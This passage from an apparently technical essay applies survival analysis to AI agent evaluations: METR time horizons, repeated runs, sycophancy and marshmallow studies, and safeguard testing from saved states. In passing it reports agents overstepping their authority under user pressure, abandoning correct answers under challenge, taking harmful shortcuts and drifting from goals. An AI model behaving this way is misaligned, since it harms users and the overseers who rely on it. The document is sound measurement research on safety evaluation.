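integrating over λ from zero to infinity. This is METR's curve exactly. (It is also the gamma model from the derivation, with a variance of 1.)

The agent succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, whereas a single half-life of one hour would give 50%, 25% and 6%. Each task has a constant hazard λ, but λ varies between tasks. The agent's successes on four-hour tasks come mostly from tasks with a low λ, which keep the average success rate up. Reading the curve as one survival process would wrongly suggest that the hazard drops from 1.67% per minute at the start to 0.83% at minute 60 and 0.33% at minute 240.

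The example does depend on tasks differing a lot. A tenth of the tasks have a half-life under 18 minutes, and another tenth have a half-life over six and a half hours.

Ord had already warned, in a footnote to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, averaging their exponential curves makes the hazard appear to decline, even if it is constant within every task. Ord did not return to the point in the 2026 post.

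Zhao extends the result to every log-logistic curve with β up to 1. These curves start at 1 and their successive derivatives alternate in sign. By a classical theorem, any such curve is an average of declining exponentials. If β is above 1, the hazard rises at first. No mixture of constant hazards can produce this, because mixing them can only make the overall hazard fall or stay level.

β is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes is almost exactly a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the exponential mixture above describes its curve well. In the newer of METR's two data releases, only one of the 20 agents that Zhao analysed had an estimated β above 1.

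### Why the curve gives only a lower bound

The hazard could also rise within each task. Suppose a task with frailty *Z* has a cumulative hazard of *Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*, where *k* is now the shape within a task. Zhao proves that a shape *k* can produce a log-logistic curve with slope β if and only if *k* is at least β.

The value of *k* cannot be below β. With *u* = (*t*/*s*)^*k*, the success curve must equal the average of exp(−*Zu*) over all tasks, and the slope of that average at *u* = 0 is minus the mean frailty. The log-logistic curve is 1/(1 + *cu*^(β/*k*)) for some constant *c*. If *k* were below β, the exponent β/*k* would be above 1, so the slope at *u* = 0 would be 0. The mean frailty would then be 0, and no agent would ever fail. For any *k* of at least β, Zhao gives a frailty distribution that produces the curve.

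Intuitively, differences between tasks can only flatten the overall curve, so each task's own curve must be at least as steep as the overall one. Likewise, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that the within-task shape is 0.6 or more, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and very uneven difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than the typical agent's 0.6.

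Ord's predictions about success rates still hold despite this objection, because they concern averages over tasks. Agents still do better than a half-life predicts on tasks far beyond their horizon, and worse on tasks far below it. But these averages don't show that an agent three hours into a task is less likely to go wrong in the next minute than it was at the start. The shape parameter of 0.37 for humans also doesn't show that people recover from mistakes better than agents do.

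### What a second run adds

METR runs each agent on each task several times, and the agreement between runs provides information that the curve doesn't. If a task of length *t* has a constant hazard λ and its runs are independent, two runs both succeed with probability exp(−λ*t*) × exp(−λ*t*), or exp(−λ × 2*t*). This is the probability that one run succeeds on a task with the same hazard and twice the length. Averaged over tasks, the share of one-hour tasks on which two runs both succeed should therefore equal the single-run success rate on two-hour tasks. Zhao shows that for a general shape *k*, the equivalent task is 2^(1/k) times as long.

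The table applies this to tasks at the 50% horizon, for a curve with β = 0.8. All three rows produce the same time-horizon curve.

| Hazard within each task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed | Equivalent length for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% | 2.4 times as long |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% | 2.0 times as long |
| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 43% | 1.4 times as long |

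Two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time if every task at this length had the same 50% chance of success, and 50% of the time if the agent always solved half of the tasks and never solved the rest. More agreement between runs means that tasks differ more in their chance of success, which flattens the overall curve more. Each task's own curve must then be steeper, with a larger *k*, to produce the slope that METR observes.

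METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task and METR ran each task six times, all six runs would have the same result on only 3% of tasks.

We can roughly estimate *k* from these figures. Suppose that on each mixed task, GPT-5 was equally likely to have succeeded one, two, three, four or five times out of six. Two randomly chosen runs of the same task would then both succeed 42% of the time across all tasks, close to the bottom row of the table. Zhao estimates GPT-5's slope at about 0.8 in the newer release (the slope in the table) and 1.1 in the older one. With a slope of 1.1, the lower bound would exclude a constant hazard even without repeated runs, although that estimate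 is uncertain.

Nguyen and Fithian compared results across all the agents and tasks with a model in which runs are independent and an agent is equally likely to succeed on all tasks that take people the same time. The model predicts that about 60% of the sets of runs by one agent on one task will be unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures. That figure is already high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent. In the data, 83% were unanimous, so tasks that take people equally long differ considerably in how hard they are for agents.

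Nguyen and Fithian also estimated how difficulty changes with the time a task takes humans, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. The suite's 30-minute tasks may happen to be about as hard for agents as its shorter ones. That is much more plausible than reading the result as a survival curve, which would mean that agents hardly ever go wrong between minute 2 and minute 30 and then start failing again.

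Runs could also agree for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a server problem that affects a whole batch, so Zhao checked whether runs of the same task agreed more often when they started close together than when they came from different batches. Across all agents, the excess correlation was −0.04 in the newer release and 0.01 in the older one, both compatible with zero. But the check is weak. In simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, it detected the excess at most 13% of the time.

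### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied the two-run method to both of METR's public releases, which contain 41,629 and 24,008 runs. The releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests. The method estimates 1/*k*, which is above 1 if the hazard falls within a task and below 1 if it rises.

None of the analyses that Zhao counts as evidence gave a 95% interval entirely above 1, so they provide no evidence of a falling hazard for any agent. For the strongest agents (horizons of at least 100 minutes), many intervals were entirely below 1, which indicates a rising hazard. The table counts these agents. GPT-5's estimate in the newer release was 0.46, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.76. This corresponds to a *k* of about 2.2, whereas the Weibull fits to the curve alone gave shapes below 1.

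| Runs or tasks included | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of at most four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

Two other analyses of the same data, which Zhao cites, support the same conclusion. Merlet Echavarría looked for the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. If hazards were constant, this length would be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon, but on average it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which corresponds to a *k* of about 1.6. An anonymous paper under review estimated the distribution of task difficulty more flexibly and also found shape parameters above 1.

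The result for the newer release depends heavily on whether the human times were measured or estimated. The median 1/*k* over the agents Zhao could analyse was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with only measured times and 0.98 with only estimated times. Both separate figures are higher than the combined one, so some of the apparent rise may come from pooling two kinds of task. Zhao gives this and errors in the human times as possible explanations but doesn't settle on either.

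Those errors are large. METR puts 80% of individual human attempts within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. Random error in the measured times would bias Zhao's method away from finding a rising hazard, so it strengthens the result. A bias that grows with task length is more worrying. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR's human times leave out failed attempts, and that including them raises agents' horizons by 28% to 47%. Multiplying every human time by the same factor would not change *k*. But if people failed more often on long tasks, or if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times would understate long tasks the most. This would make the success curve look too steep and raise the estimate of *k*.

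Even with perfect human times, reading *k* as the shape within a task requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption: an agent's chance of getting through the first hour of a four-hour task must be the same as if that hour were the whole task. METR's data generally can't test this because they show only how often agents reach the end. If success falls with task length, a single survival curve can always fit those results, whatever happened during the tasks. Zhao's experiments, which gave models the same steps in shorter and longer tasks, show that the assumption can fail.

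Without the prefix assumption, a *k* above 1 means only that a task's difficulty for an agent rises more than proportionally with the time it takes a human. This is a reasonable description of METR's tasks, and it leaves open whether agents deteriorate as they work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) gives a similarly cautious interpretation of results on a set of mathematical programming problems. An exponential curve and METR's logistic curve ranked the models nearly the same, and the paper treats the fitted horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as measurements of a mechanism.

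The evidence therefore does not support Ord's conclusion that agents' hazards fall during a task. It supports the opposite conclusion only under assumptions that may not hold. There is much stronger evidence that tasks that take humans the same amount of time differ widely.

### Comparing two agents, and harm instead of failure

METR's published comparisons avoid the survivor problem. Both agents attempt the same four-hour tasks, and no task drops out because an agent failed a shorter one. The problem appears if someone converts the curves into hazards and divides one agent's hazard by the other's.

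Suppose a new agent halves the hazard of every task in the mixture example. Its 50% horizon doubles from 60 to 120 minutes, and its success rate on tasks of length *t* becomes 120/(120 + *t*). By the gamma formula from the derivation, the ratio of the two apparent hazards rises from 0.50 at the start to 0.67 at minute 60 and 0.83 at minute 240, even though the new agent's advantage is the same on every task at every minute. Horizons do not have this problem, since the new agent's 50% and 80% horizons are both exactly twice the old agent's.

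METR's data measure how much tasks differ in difficulty, but tasks may differ more or less in how likely they are to lead to harm. An agent can struggle with a task without taking a harmful shortcut, and it can do harm on a task it finds easy. Rerunning the tasks on which an agent did harm, as suggested earlier, would directly measure differences in the likelihood of harm.

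## Controlled experiments on multi-turn and multi-step failure

METR's time-horizon data don't record the turn or step at which an agent first went wrong, but some experiments do, so researchers can estimate hazards from them directly. In two of the largest experiments, though, the conclusions are based on surviving episodes alone or failed episodes alone, so a change in the mix of episodes can be mistaken for a change in the agent.

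### Keeping only correct first answers

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) measured how long nine language models stick to a correct answer under pressure, using a benchmark of 700 questions in 39 academic subjects. After the model answers, a scripted user challenges it up to eight times, for example by asking whether it is sure, claiming to be an expert, or asserting a particular wrong answer. The first wrong answer counts as the failure, and a conversation that is still correct after eight challenges is censored. The data cover 36,951 turns.

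Li and colleagues kept only the conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. This was reasonable, because a model can't be talked out of a correct answer it never gave. But whether the first answer is correct depends on the model, so it is a post-treatment variable in any comparison between models. A strong model gets many hard questions right, so its sample includes more of them than a weak model's sample, which consists mostly of easy questions.

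Suppose that half of the questions are easy and half are hard. A strong model answers 95% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones correctly, and a weak model answers 90% and 30%. After a correct answer, either model gives in to the first challenge 5% of the time on an easy question and 20% of the time on a hard one. Only conversations that start with a correct answer count, so hard questions make up 46% of the strong model's conversations and 25% of the weak model's. The strong model therefore gives in to the first challenge 11.9% of the time and the weak model 8.8%, a hazard ratio of 1.36, even though both give in equally often on questions of the same difficulty.

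This bias is present from the first period, unlike the one in the worked example. It can also go in the other direction. If a weak model's correct answers to hard questions are often lucky guesses, it may abandon them more easily. Li and colleagues adjust for subject and four levels of difficulty, which should remove some of the imbalance, but questions within a level still differ.

There are two simple ways to avoid the problem. One is to compare models only on the questions that all nine answered correctly at first, which is feasible because they all received the same questions. The other is to measure from the initial question and report the share of all 700 questions that each model answered correctly at first and was still answering correctly after each challenge. This second measure combines knowledge with firmness, but it excludes no questions.

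*SWE-Residual* (2026) has a similar problem with coding agents. It has agents take over half-finished tasks from earlier work, and counts only tasks that each agent had completed from a clean start. Three agents failed 62% to 81% of these. The two that did best from a clean start failed most often from the inherited states. This could mean that strong agents are worse at taking over somebody else's work, but strong agents also complete harder tasks from a clean start, so their selected tasks are probably harder. Some of the failures may also be bad luck, because an agent that completes a task once would not complete it every time. A second clean run on the same tasks would show how often agents fail them even without inherited work.

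### Does accumulated drift protect a conversation?

Li and colleagues' main finding is that the hazard is related to how much the user's messages change from turn to turn. They convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and define the *jump* at a turn as one minus the cosine similarity between that message's embedding and the previous one's. *Cumulative drift* is the sum of all jumps so far. A large jump was associated with a much higher hazard, about 4.7 times as high for GPT-4o. High cumulative drift was associated with a lower hazard, which they interpret as models adapting to a shifting conversation.

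Cumulative drift can only grow, so longer conversations have more of it. In some models, length alone can therefore make drift look protective. It can't in Li and colleagues' Cox model, which compares conversations that have reached the same turn and so have had the same number of jumps.

Selection still can. Write *D(t)* for the jump at turn *t* and *C(t − 1)* for the sum of the earlier jumps. The Cox model contains both the current jump and the cumulative drift, and its drift terms can be rearranged as

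β₁D(t) + β₂[C(t − 1) + D(t)] = (β₁ + β₂)D(t) + β₂C(t − 1).

The coefficient on cumulative drift, β₂, therefore measures the association between earlier jumps and failure at the current turn, among conversations that survived those jumps. If large jumps are dangerous, as Li and colleagues find, conversations that survived many of them tend to be those that were less prone to failure to begin with.

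Suppose half of the conversations are firm, with a hazard of 2% after a small jump and 8% after a large one, and half are shaky, with hazards of 10% and 40%. Suppose also that earlier jumps have no lasting effect on either kind. After three large jumps, 22% of the surviving conversations are shaky, compared with 44% after three small jumps. If the next jump is small, the hazard is 3.7% for the group with large jumps and 5.5% for the group with small ones. A history of large jumps appears to cut the hazard by about a third, but only because more of the shaky conversations have already failed.

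Li and colleagues conclude that cumulative drift is "genuinely protective" and not a statistical artifact. They repeated the analysis with *accelerated failure time* models, in which a covariate stretches or shrinks the time to failure instead of multiplying the hazard. Cumulative drift again looked protective across the language models, stretching the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. In the Cox model, a standard check also found no sign that the effect of cumulative drift changed over the conversation.

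This agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on Cox's assumption of proportional hazards. It provides little evidence about selection, which affects both kinds of statistical model in the same direction, for every language model. The second analysis may be weaker than the first because it uses one summary of drift for each conversation. If that summary stops at the failure, a conversation that fails at turn 2 has one jump in its total and a conversation that reaches turn 8 has seven. Longer survival would then automatically raise cumulative drift, and drift would appear protective even if it had no effect on failure.

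It is unclear from the description of the method whether the drift summaries stop at the failure. The total of 36,951 turns is not a multiple of eight or nine, so at least some conversations are missing their later turns. The accelerated models also predict the last round suspiciously well. Their Brier score, the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, is between 0.000 and 0.062 at round 8, although 52 of the 140 test conversations in the monitoring analysis never failed. Either the drift summaries contain information about how long a conversation lasted, or the score counts conversations that reached the limit as failures.

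The paper also reports a result in the opposite direction. Its high-risk group, described as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift, had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. If that description is right, high drift is associated with early failure. However, the medians vary with the survival model used, which suggests that the groups were instead based on each model's predicted risk.

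The term "drift" also overstates what the study measured. The user's messages come from eight templates, six of them fixed and two that vary only in the wrong answer they insert, so the size of a jump depends mostly on which template follows which. A large jump may be dangerous because of the new message's content, such as a confident wrong answer, rather than a change of topic.

A better test would prevent conversations from dropping out before the comparison. For each question, an experimenter could write two histories in which the model has answered correctly every time, one with varied challenges and one with repetitive ones. The next challenge would be the same in both. If the model gave in less often after the varied history, adaptation would be a good explanation. Scripted replies might affect a model differently from its own, so they would ideally be built from its actual correct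 answers.

These objections don't rule out using drift to predict failure. Li and colleagues built a monitor that raised an alert before the failure in 76% of 88 failing conversations, and in 19% of the 52 that never failed. A simple threshold on drift raised alerts in 62% and 32%, respectively. A monitor only has to identify which surviving conversations are at risk, but deliberately making conversations drift to protect them would rely on the claim that drift itself lowers the risk.

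### Early and late failures in the marshmallow task

Bogdanov and colleagues can compare conditions much more cleanly because they set them before each run. Their 84,540 runs of the marshmallow task used eight model families and varied four factors in every combination: whether agents saw what their peers did, the age of the agent's assigned persona, how much that persona wanted the marshmallow, and whether the agent had to question itself before deciding. The 64 combinations for each family give 512 cells of about 165 runs each.

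About 17% of agents took the early reward, 14,025 in all. The survival curves fall steeply at first, then flatten, and 6.2% of agents took the reward at the first opportunity. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku almost never took it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 mostly failed early, while failures for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small peaked early and rose again in the last six steps.

Their hazard model gives one odds ratio per factor for the whole run. Compared with an adult persona, a child persona multiplied the odds of claiming at a step by 8.65 and a senior persona by 5.60. Compulsory self-questioning raised the odds slightly, by a factor of 1.10. Seeing peers made no clear difference (odds ratio 0.99, p = 0.51), and the restricted mean survival times were nearly identical, at 16.48 steps with peers visible and 16.47 without. Unlike the restricted means, the odds ratios depend partly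 on comparisons among survivors, though the direction of an effect as large as 8.65 is not in doubt.

The hazard in the pooled curve falls partly because the curve mixes very different agents. A fall within a single cell is better evidence that agents really change, because every run in a cell has the same model, persona and instructions. The early spikes still appear in the hazards that Bogdanov and colleagues plot separately by condition. A plausible reason is that an agent sees its earlier decisions to wait and keeps acting consistently with them.

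Bogdanov and colleagues also studied why agents failed, using the text each agent wrote just before it claimed. Impulse or craving accounted for 42.6% of these explanations in the first six steps but 16.0% in the last six, when weighing costs and benefits accounted for 42.4% and fatigue for 19.7%. They suggest that language models may have learned how people talk about self-control, or that the task makes talk of fatigue more natural after a long wait.

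A third explanation is that the agents that fail early differ from those that fail late. Child personas gave impulsive reasons in 53.8% of their failures and senior personas in 18.7%. Among models, GPT-OSS-20B gave impulsive reasons 58.5% of the time, while Claude 3 Haiku weighed costs and benefits 71.9% of the time. If impulsive agents fail first, fewer of them remain to fail late, and the reasons will shift even if no agent changes how it explains itself. Personas alone could account for much of the shift. If about two thirds of early failures came from child personas and the rest from senior personas, the share of impulsive reasons would be close to the early figure of 42.6%. If all late failures came from senior personas, the share would drop to 18.7%, close to the late figure.

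The same applies to self-contradiction, which rises from 0.8% of explanations in early failures to 2.8% in late ones. Devstral Small, which often fails late, contradicts itself in 4.6% of its explanations. It accounts for under a tenth of all failures but nearly a third of the contradictions. Comparing early and late explanations within each cell would separate the two effects.

One of the study's figures shows a selection effect. It plots the share of an agent's peers that have already claimed, averaged over the agents still waiting. For any one agent this share can't fall, because a peer can't undo a claim, but the average sometimes does. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that agents with many defecting peers are more likely to claim and leave, so the remaining agents have seen fewer defections.

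### Describing failure times among failures only

Bogdanov and colleagues report a median failure time of about 17 steps among the agents that failed. This can't be right, since over a third of those agents claimed at the first opportunity, and the restricted mean of 16.47 steps is too low for such a median. If agents that waited to the end count as lasting 19 steps, that mean implies that the failing agents lasted 4.6 steps on average. The reported figure is probably an average of the medians in the 512 cells, including agents that never claimed.

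Even a correct median among failures would be hard to interpret, because it depends on where observation stops. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 simulated work scenarios, in which a simulated user pressed the agent for up to four turns to overstep its authority. In 93 of the 170 unsafe episodes they examined closely (55%), the first unsafe act came in the first two turns, which they describe as before any extended interaction.

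However, a constant hazard would give nearly the same figure. If the hazard is *h* at every turn, the share of failures in the first two of four turns is

[1 − (1 − h)²] / [1 − (1 − h)⁴] = 1 / [1 + (1 − h)²],

which is always above one half. Across the main evaluation, 47.1% of episodes were unsafe. A constant hazard that produced this rate would put 58% of the failures in the first two turns, so 55% is no sign that failures cluster early.

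The share of failures that come early also depends on how dangerous the agent is. With a constant hazard of 40% per turn, 74% of failures come in the first two turns, but with a hazard of 5%, only 53% do. A safer agent therefore seems to fail later, even if its risk never changes during an episode. In the same analysis, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed early in 9 of its 10 unsafe episodes and Gemini 3 Flash Preview in none of its 10. This difference does not show that the newer model deteriorates over time. The two sets of episodes also involve different kinds of risk, and Jia and colleagues warn that their counts do not represent the models' failure rates.

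A second experiment by Jia and colleagues is more informative about how risk changes over time because it keeps every episode. When they raised the limit from four turns to ten in 180 scenarios, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. If every scenario had the same constant hazard per turn, the share would have reached about 76%. Many episodes presumably ended before the tenth turn, and the agent was probably least likely to give in in the scenarios that were still safe after four turns. In scenarios designed to make errors accumulate, the share rose more, from 62.9% to 80.0%.

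### The same steps in a short task and a long one

Zhao avoids comparing survivors by scoring the same steps in tasks of different lengths. The task is a chain of small sums. The model receives a starting value and two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and computes

x(k) = a(k) × x(k − 1) + b(k)

for each step *k*, with every value between 0 and 9. A 24-step task consists of the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, with the same starting value and the same coefficients. The model, Qwen3-8B, attempted each of 100 tasks eight times at each length.

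The measure is the share of runs that get all of the first 24 steps right. It includes every run, so there is no risk set to become unbalanced. In the first experiment, 697 of 800 runs got those steps right when the task stopped at step 24, and 573 of 800 did when it continued to step 48, a difference of 15.5 percentage points. The short version did better on 65 tasks and worse on 17, with 18 ties. If length made no difference to any task, each task's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so Zhao calculated a p-value by flipping the signs at random. It was below 0.0001.

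Zhao repeated the comparison on new tasks, then with a second model, gpt-oss-20b, for which the tasks had to be longer.

| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Steps scored | Advantage of the short version (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 1–24 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 1–24 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
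| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 1–24 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Third set of tasks | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 1–24 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 1–48 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

Some of the gpt-oss-20b difference comes from runs that gave no readable answer, which Zhao counts as failures. The long version had 69 of these, and counting them all as correct would still leave a difference of at least 22.8 points.

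Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B seems to come from the longer lists in the prompt. Zhao tested this by giving the model lists of 48 numbers but asking for only the first 24 values. The longer lists lowered performance by 11.5 points, while asking for more values lowered it by only 1.3, which is compatible with zero. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists lowered performance by 16.9 points and asking for more values lowered it by 11.4. The requests for fewer values also contained an extra sentence, so the effect of asking for more isn't completely isolated.

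These differences show that the same steps can be harder inside a longer task, so the prefix assumption fails here. They do not by themselves show that a model gets worse during a run, because they compare runs of different lengths. On Qwen3-8B with the recommended settings, however, the short and long versions were almost equally accurate up to step 18 and diverged only after that. On steps 19 to 24, the failure rate among runs that were still correct was 1.8% in the short version and 13.4% in the long one. This comparison includes only survivors, but it is fairly safe because the versions' accuracy differed by only 2 points at step 18 and the two sets of survivors were still nearly the same.

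Zhao separately tests whether hazard rises within a run, using only the long tasks. If a task's average hazard doesn't rise, the chance of getting all 48 steps right is at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. Zhao estimates that square from pairs of runs on the same task, so differences between tasks can't distort the result. In the pilot, the share of runs with all 48 steps right was 49.5 percentage points below this minimum. The gap was 52 to 63 points in the other Qwen3-8B experiments and 13 points for gpt-oss-20b. At least some tasks therefore had a higher average hazard in the second half.

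Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24. Its failure rate fell to between 1.4% and 4.6% per block of six steps, about the same as at the start of a short task. The later sums were therefore no harder in themselves. Either the longer lists or the model's own earlier reasoning had raised the failure rate, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

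This is the best evidence in these studies of real deterioration within a run, but the task is narrow. Both models were small open models that used no tools and could do no harm. An equivalent experiment on a safeguard would put the same trap at the same step of a short task and a long one, and compare all the runs that started. This would show whether task length matters when the timing of the trap is fixed, whereas the imagined vaccine trial varies the timing of the exposure.

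### Restarting both arms from saved states

Software agents also allow a more direct solution. At the start of block 6, the evaluator saves the complete state of every surviving episode in one arm, then continues each saved state twice, once with the safeguard and once without it. The two sets of continuations start from identical states, so they contain the same mix of tasks. In the worked example, this method gives the correct ratio with the survivors of either arm.

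| Source of the block 6 states | Ordinary + tempting tasks | Hazard without safeguard | Hazard with safeguard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded survivors | 475 + 164 | 11.74% | 5.87% | 0.50 |
| Unsafeguarded survivors | 452 + 39 | 5.01% | 2.51% | 0.50 |
| Each arm's own survivors (the usual comparison) | different in each arm | 5.01% | 5.87% | 1.17 |

This improves on randomly switching off the safeguard for half of the survivors, because every state appears in both groups and the evaluator can restart it as often as the budget allows. Restarting each safeguarded survivor twenty times would give about 750 failures with the safeguard and 1,500 without it. But repeated restarts of one state are not independent evidence about other tasks, so the evaluator still needs many different states.

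The evaluator can also run the same tasks from the beginning in both arms to find out whether the safeguard has faded. If the ratio is 0.50 both in block 1 and from the saved states, the safeguard still works as well on those tasks as it did at the start.

The saved state has to be complete. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, show how much work this takes. To find the step at which a failed coding run was lost, they restarted the agent many times from successive points in the run and measured how often it succeeded. They rebuilt each point by repeating the recorded commands in a fresh environment and checking every output and every changed file against the original, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. The restarted agent received the original conversation and only as many steps as it would have had left.

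Shen and colleagues could rebuild only 70 of 94 runs exactly. They excluded the others, which printed values that changed each time. That is reasonable for their purpose, but in a comparison of two arms it could reintroduce selection if one arm produces more of these runs. Saving the environment directly, without replaying commands, would avoid some of these losses, but not all. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that restores both an agent's conversation and its files, but it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, such as sending an email.

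Restarting episodes in the same arm that produced them is a useful check on completeness. In the worked example, safeguarded survivors restarted with the safeguard should fail about 5.87% of the time in block 6, as they did originally. Shen and colleagues made a similar check by comparing restarts from the beginning with ordinary runs.

Carry-over from the earlier arm is harder to remove, because the conversation is part of the state. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested recent models in a simulated stock-trading task. Most kept to their goal under pressure but often drifted when continuing a conversation in which a weaker agent had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Similarly, if a safeguard stopped an action in block 2, the notice is still in the conversation in block 6 and may keep the agent cautious after the evaluator has switched the safeguard off.

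If such notices cut the hazard without the safeguard by a quarter, from 11.74% to 8.81%, the ratio from safeguarded survivors would be 0.67, and the safeguard would wrongly appear to have faded. The unsafeguarded survivors have no notices in their conversations and would still give 0.50, so saving states from both arms is worthwhile. Deleting the notices might help, but it would create conversations that no agent actually had.

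The evaluator must also avoid selecting states or results afterwards. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents that resume after an error with agents that start the goal again. One analysis excludes the cases in which the agent corrected itself. Of the 13 early goals left in each arm, resuming succeeded on 3 and restarting on 12. But the paper acknowledges that the exclusion leaves a different population in each arm, so the difference is not a fair estimate of the benefit of restarting. In a separate comparison that counts all the goals, at a higher sampling temperature, resuming succeeded on 47 of 60 and restarting on 58.

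Several studies have used parts of this design, mostly to study recovery from errors. Zhuang and colleagues compared recovery methods by starting them from identical copies of a failed state. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) inserted either the first steps or nearly all the steps of earlier successful and failed runs into new runs, and reran every tool call so that the results matched the current environment. Shen and colleagues restarted one agent at a time from runs that had failed.

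None of these experiments takes all the episodes that survived to a given step and compares two safeguards from those states. States from runs that later failed are not a substitute, because they are worse than the typical state at that step. Shen and colleagues' results still show why restarting is worth the effort. When four AI judges read the same failed runs and tried to name the first mistake, only 7 of their 188 answers identified the step where the agent's chance of success fell most.

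Finally, the ratio applies to the arm that produced the states. In the worked example, survivors from either arm give the same ratio only because the safeguard halves the hazard of every task. In the earlier example, where the safeguard detects the trap in half of the tasks and does nothing for the rest, the ratio in block 6 would be 0.34 when restarting from safeguarded survivors and 0.55 when restarting from unsafeguarded survivors. Both ratios are correct, but an evaluator needs the first to decide whether to switch off a safeguard partway through an episode and the second to decide whether to add one to episodes already running without it.

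## Time to harmful failure in deployed systems

A company that has released an agent can rarely restart its customers' work from a saved state, and it seldom assigns safeguards at random. It usually has only a log of who used which version and when something went wrong. The unit of analysis is now the *installation*, meaning one customer's copy of a system, which may run for months. Comparing surviving installations is biased in the same way as comparing surviving episodes, and the bias is again small while few of the risky installations have failed. Deployment also introduces other distortions, some of which can be larger.

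### A fleet of aircraft with a falling failure rate

In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963), Proschan studied air-conditioning failures in a fleet of Boeing 720 jets. When Proschan pooled the times between failures from all the planes, the failure rate seemed to fall with time since the last repair, as if the equipment improved with use. Within each plane the rate was roughly constant, but it differed between planes.

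The failure rate fell because the data mixed planes with different constant rates, and the more reliable planes supplied most of the long intervals. Zhao explains METR's success curve in the same way.

Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, describes Proschan's tests on 17 of these systems. Proschan found no significant trend within the planes, but his test on the pooled intervals rejected a single constant failure rate for the whole fleet (p = 0.007). Lindqvist refitted the data with a gamma frailty for each plane and estimated its variance at about 0.11. In the refit, the failure rate rose slightly with age, by about 12% each time a system's age doubled (p = 0.022). The pooled rate therefore fell even though the planes' own rates were, if anything, rising.

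Individual planes were less regular than this suggests. *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models* (2026) plots 13 of the planes, and one plane's failures get closer together over time while another's get further apart.

A variance of 0.11 produced a detectable fall, but it would hardly distort a comparison. Suppose a second fleet's air conditioners failed at half the rate on every plane. By the time 61% of the first fleet's air conditioners had failed at least once, the gamma formula from the derivation gives a hazard ratio for first failures of 0.53 instead of 0.50.

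### First failures and repeated failures

Proschan's planes went back into service after each repair, so the fleet kept the planes that failed most often. The pooled failure rate fell because Proschan measured time from each plane's last repair. If he had divided each month's failures by the hours flown that month, planes with constant failure rates would have given a constant overall rate, provided each plane's monthly hours stayed the same.

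If the analysis of a deployed agent stops at each installation's first harmful failure, the risky installations again leave the risk set. The evaluator can keep them in by letting installations continue to run and counting every failure. The table below applies the worked example to 1,000 installations per arm, half of them doing risky work. Each block lasts a month, and an installation can fail at most once a month.

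| After a harmful failure | Month 6 rate, no safeguard | Month 6 rate, safeguard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation keeps running unchanged | 21.00% | 10.50% | 0.50 |
| Half of the affected customers leave | 11.74% | 8.17% | 0.70 |
| All of the affected customers leave | 5.01% | 5.87% | 1.17 |
| Nobody leaves, but a fix makes the installation ordinary | 3.48% | 4.11% | 1.18 |

In the last row, both arms still contain all their original customers, so there is no survivor selection. The ratio rises because engineers repair installations after they fail, and more installations fail without the safeguard. Counting repeated failures removes the bias only if a failure doesn't affect whether a customer stays or how risky their installation is.

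Repeated failures, like repeated runs of a task, also provide information about frailty. But Lindqvist points out that it's impossible to tell from one unit's history whether the unit is inherently risky or each failure makes the next more likely. For example, an agent that saves false information to its memory during a failure could become more likely to fail again.

### Disengagements per mile

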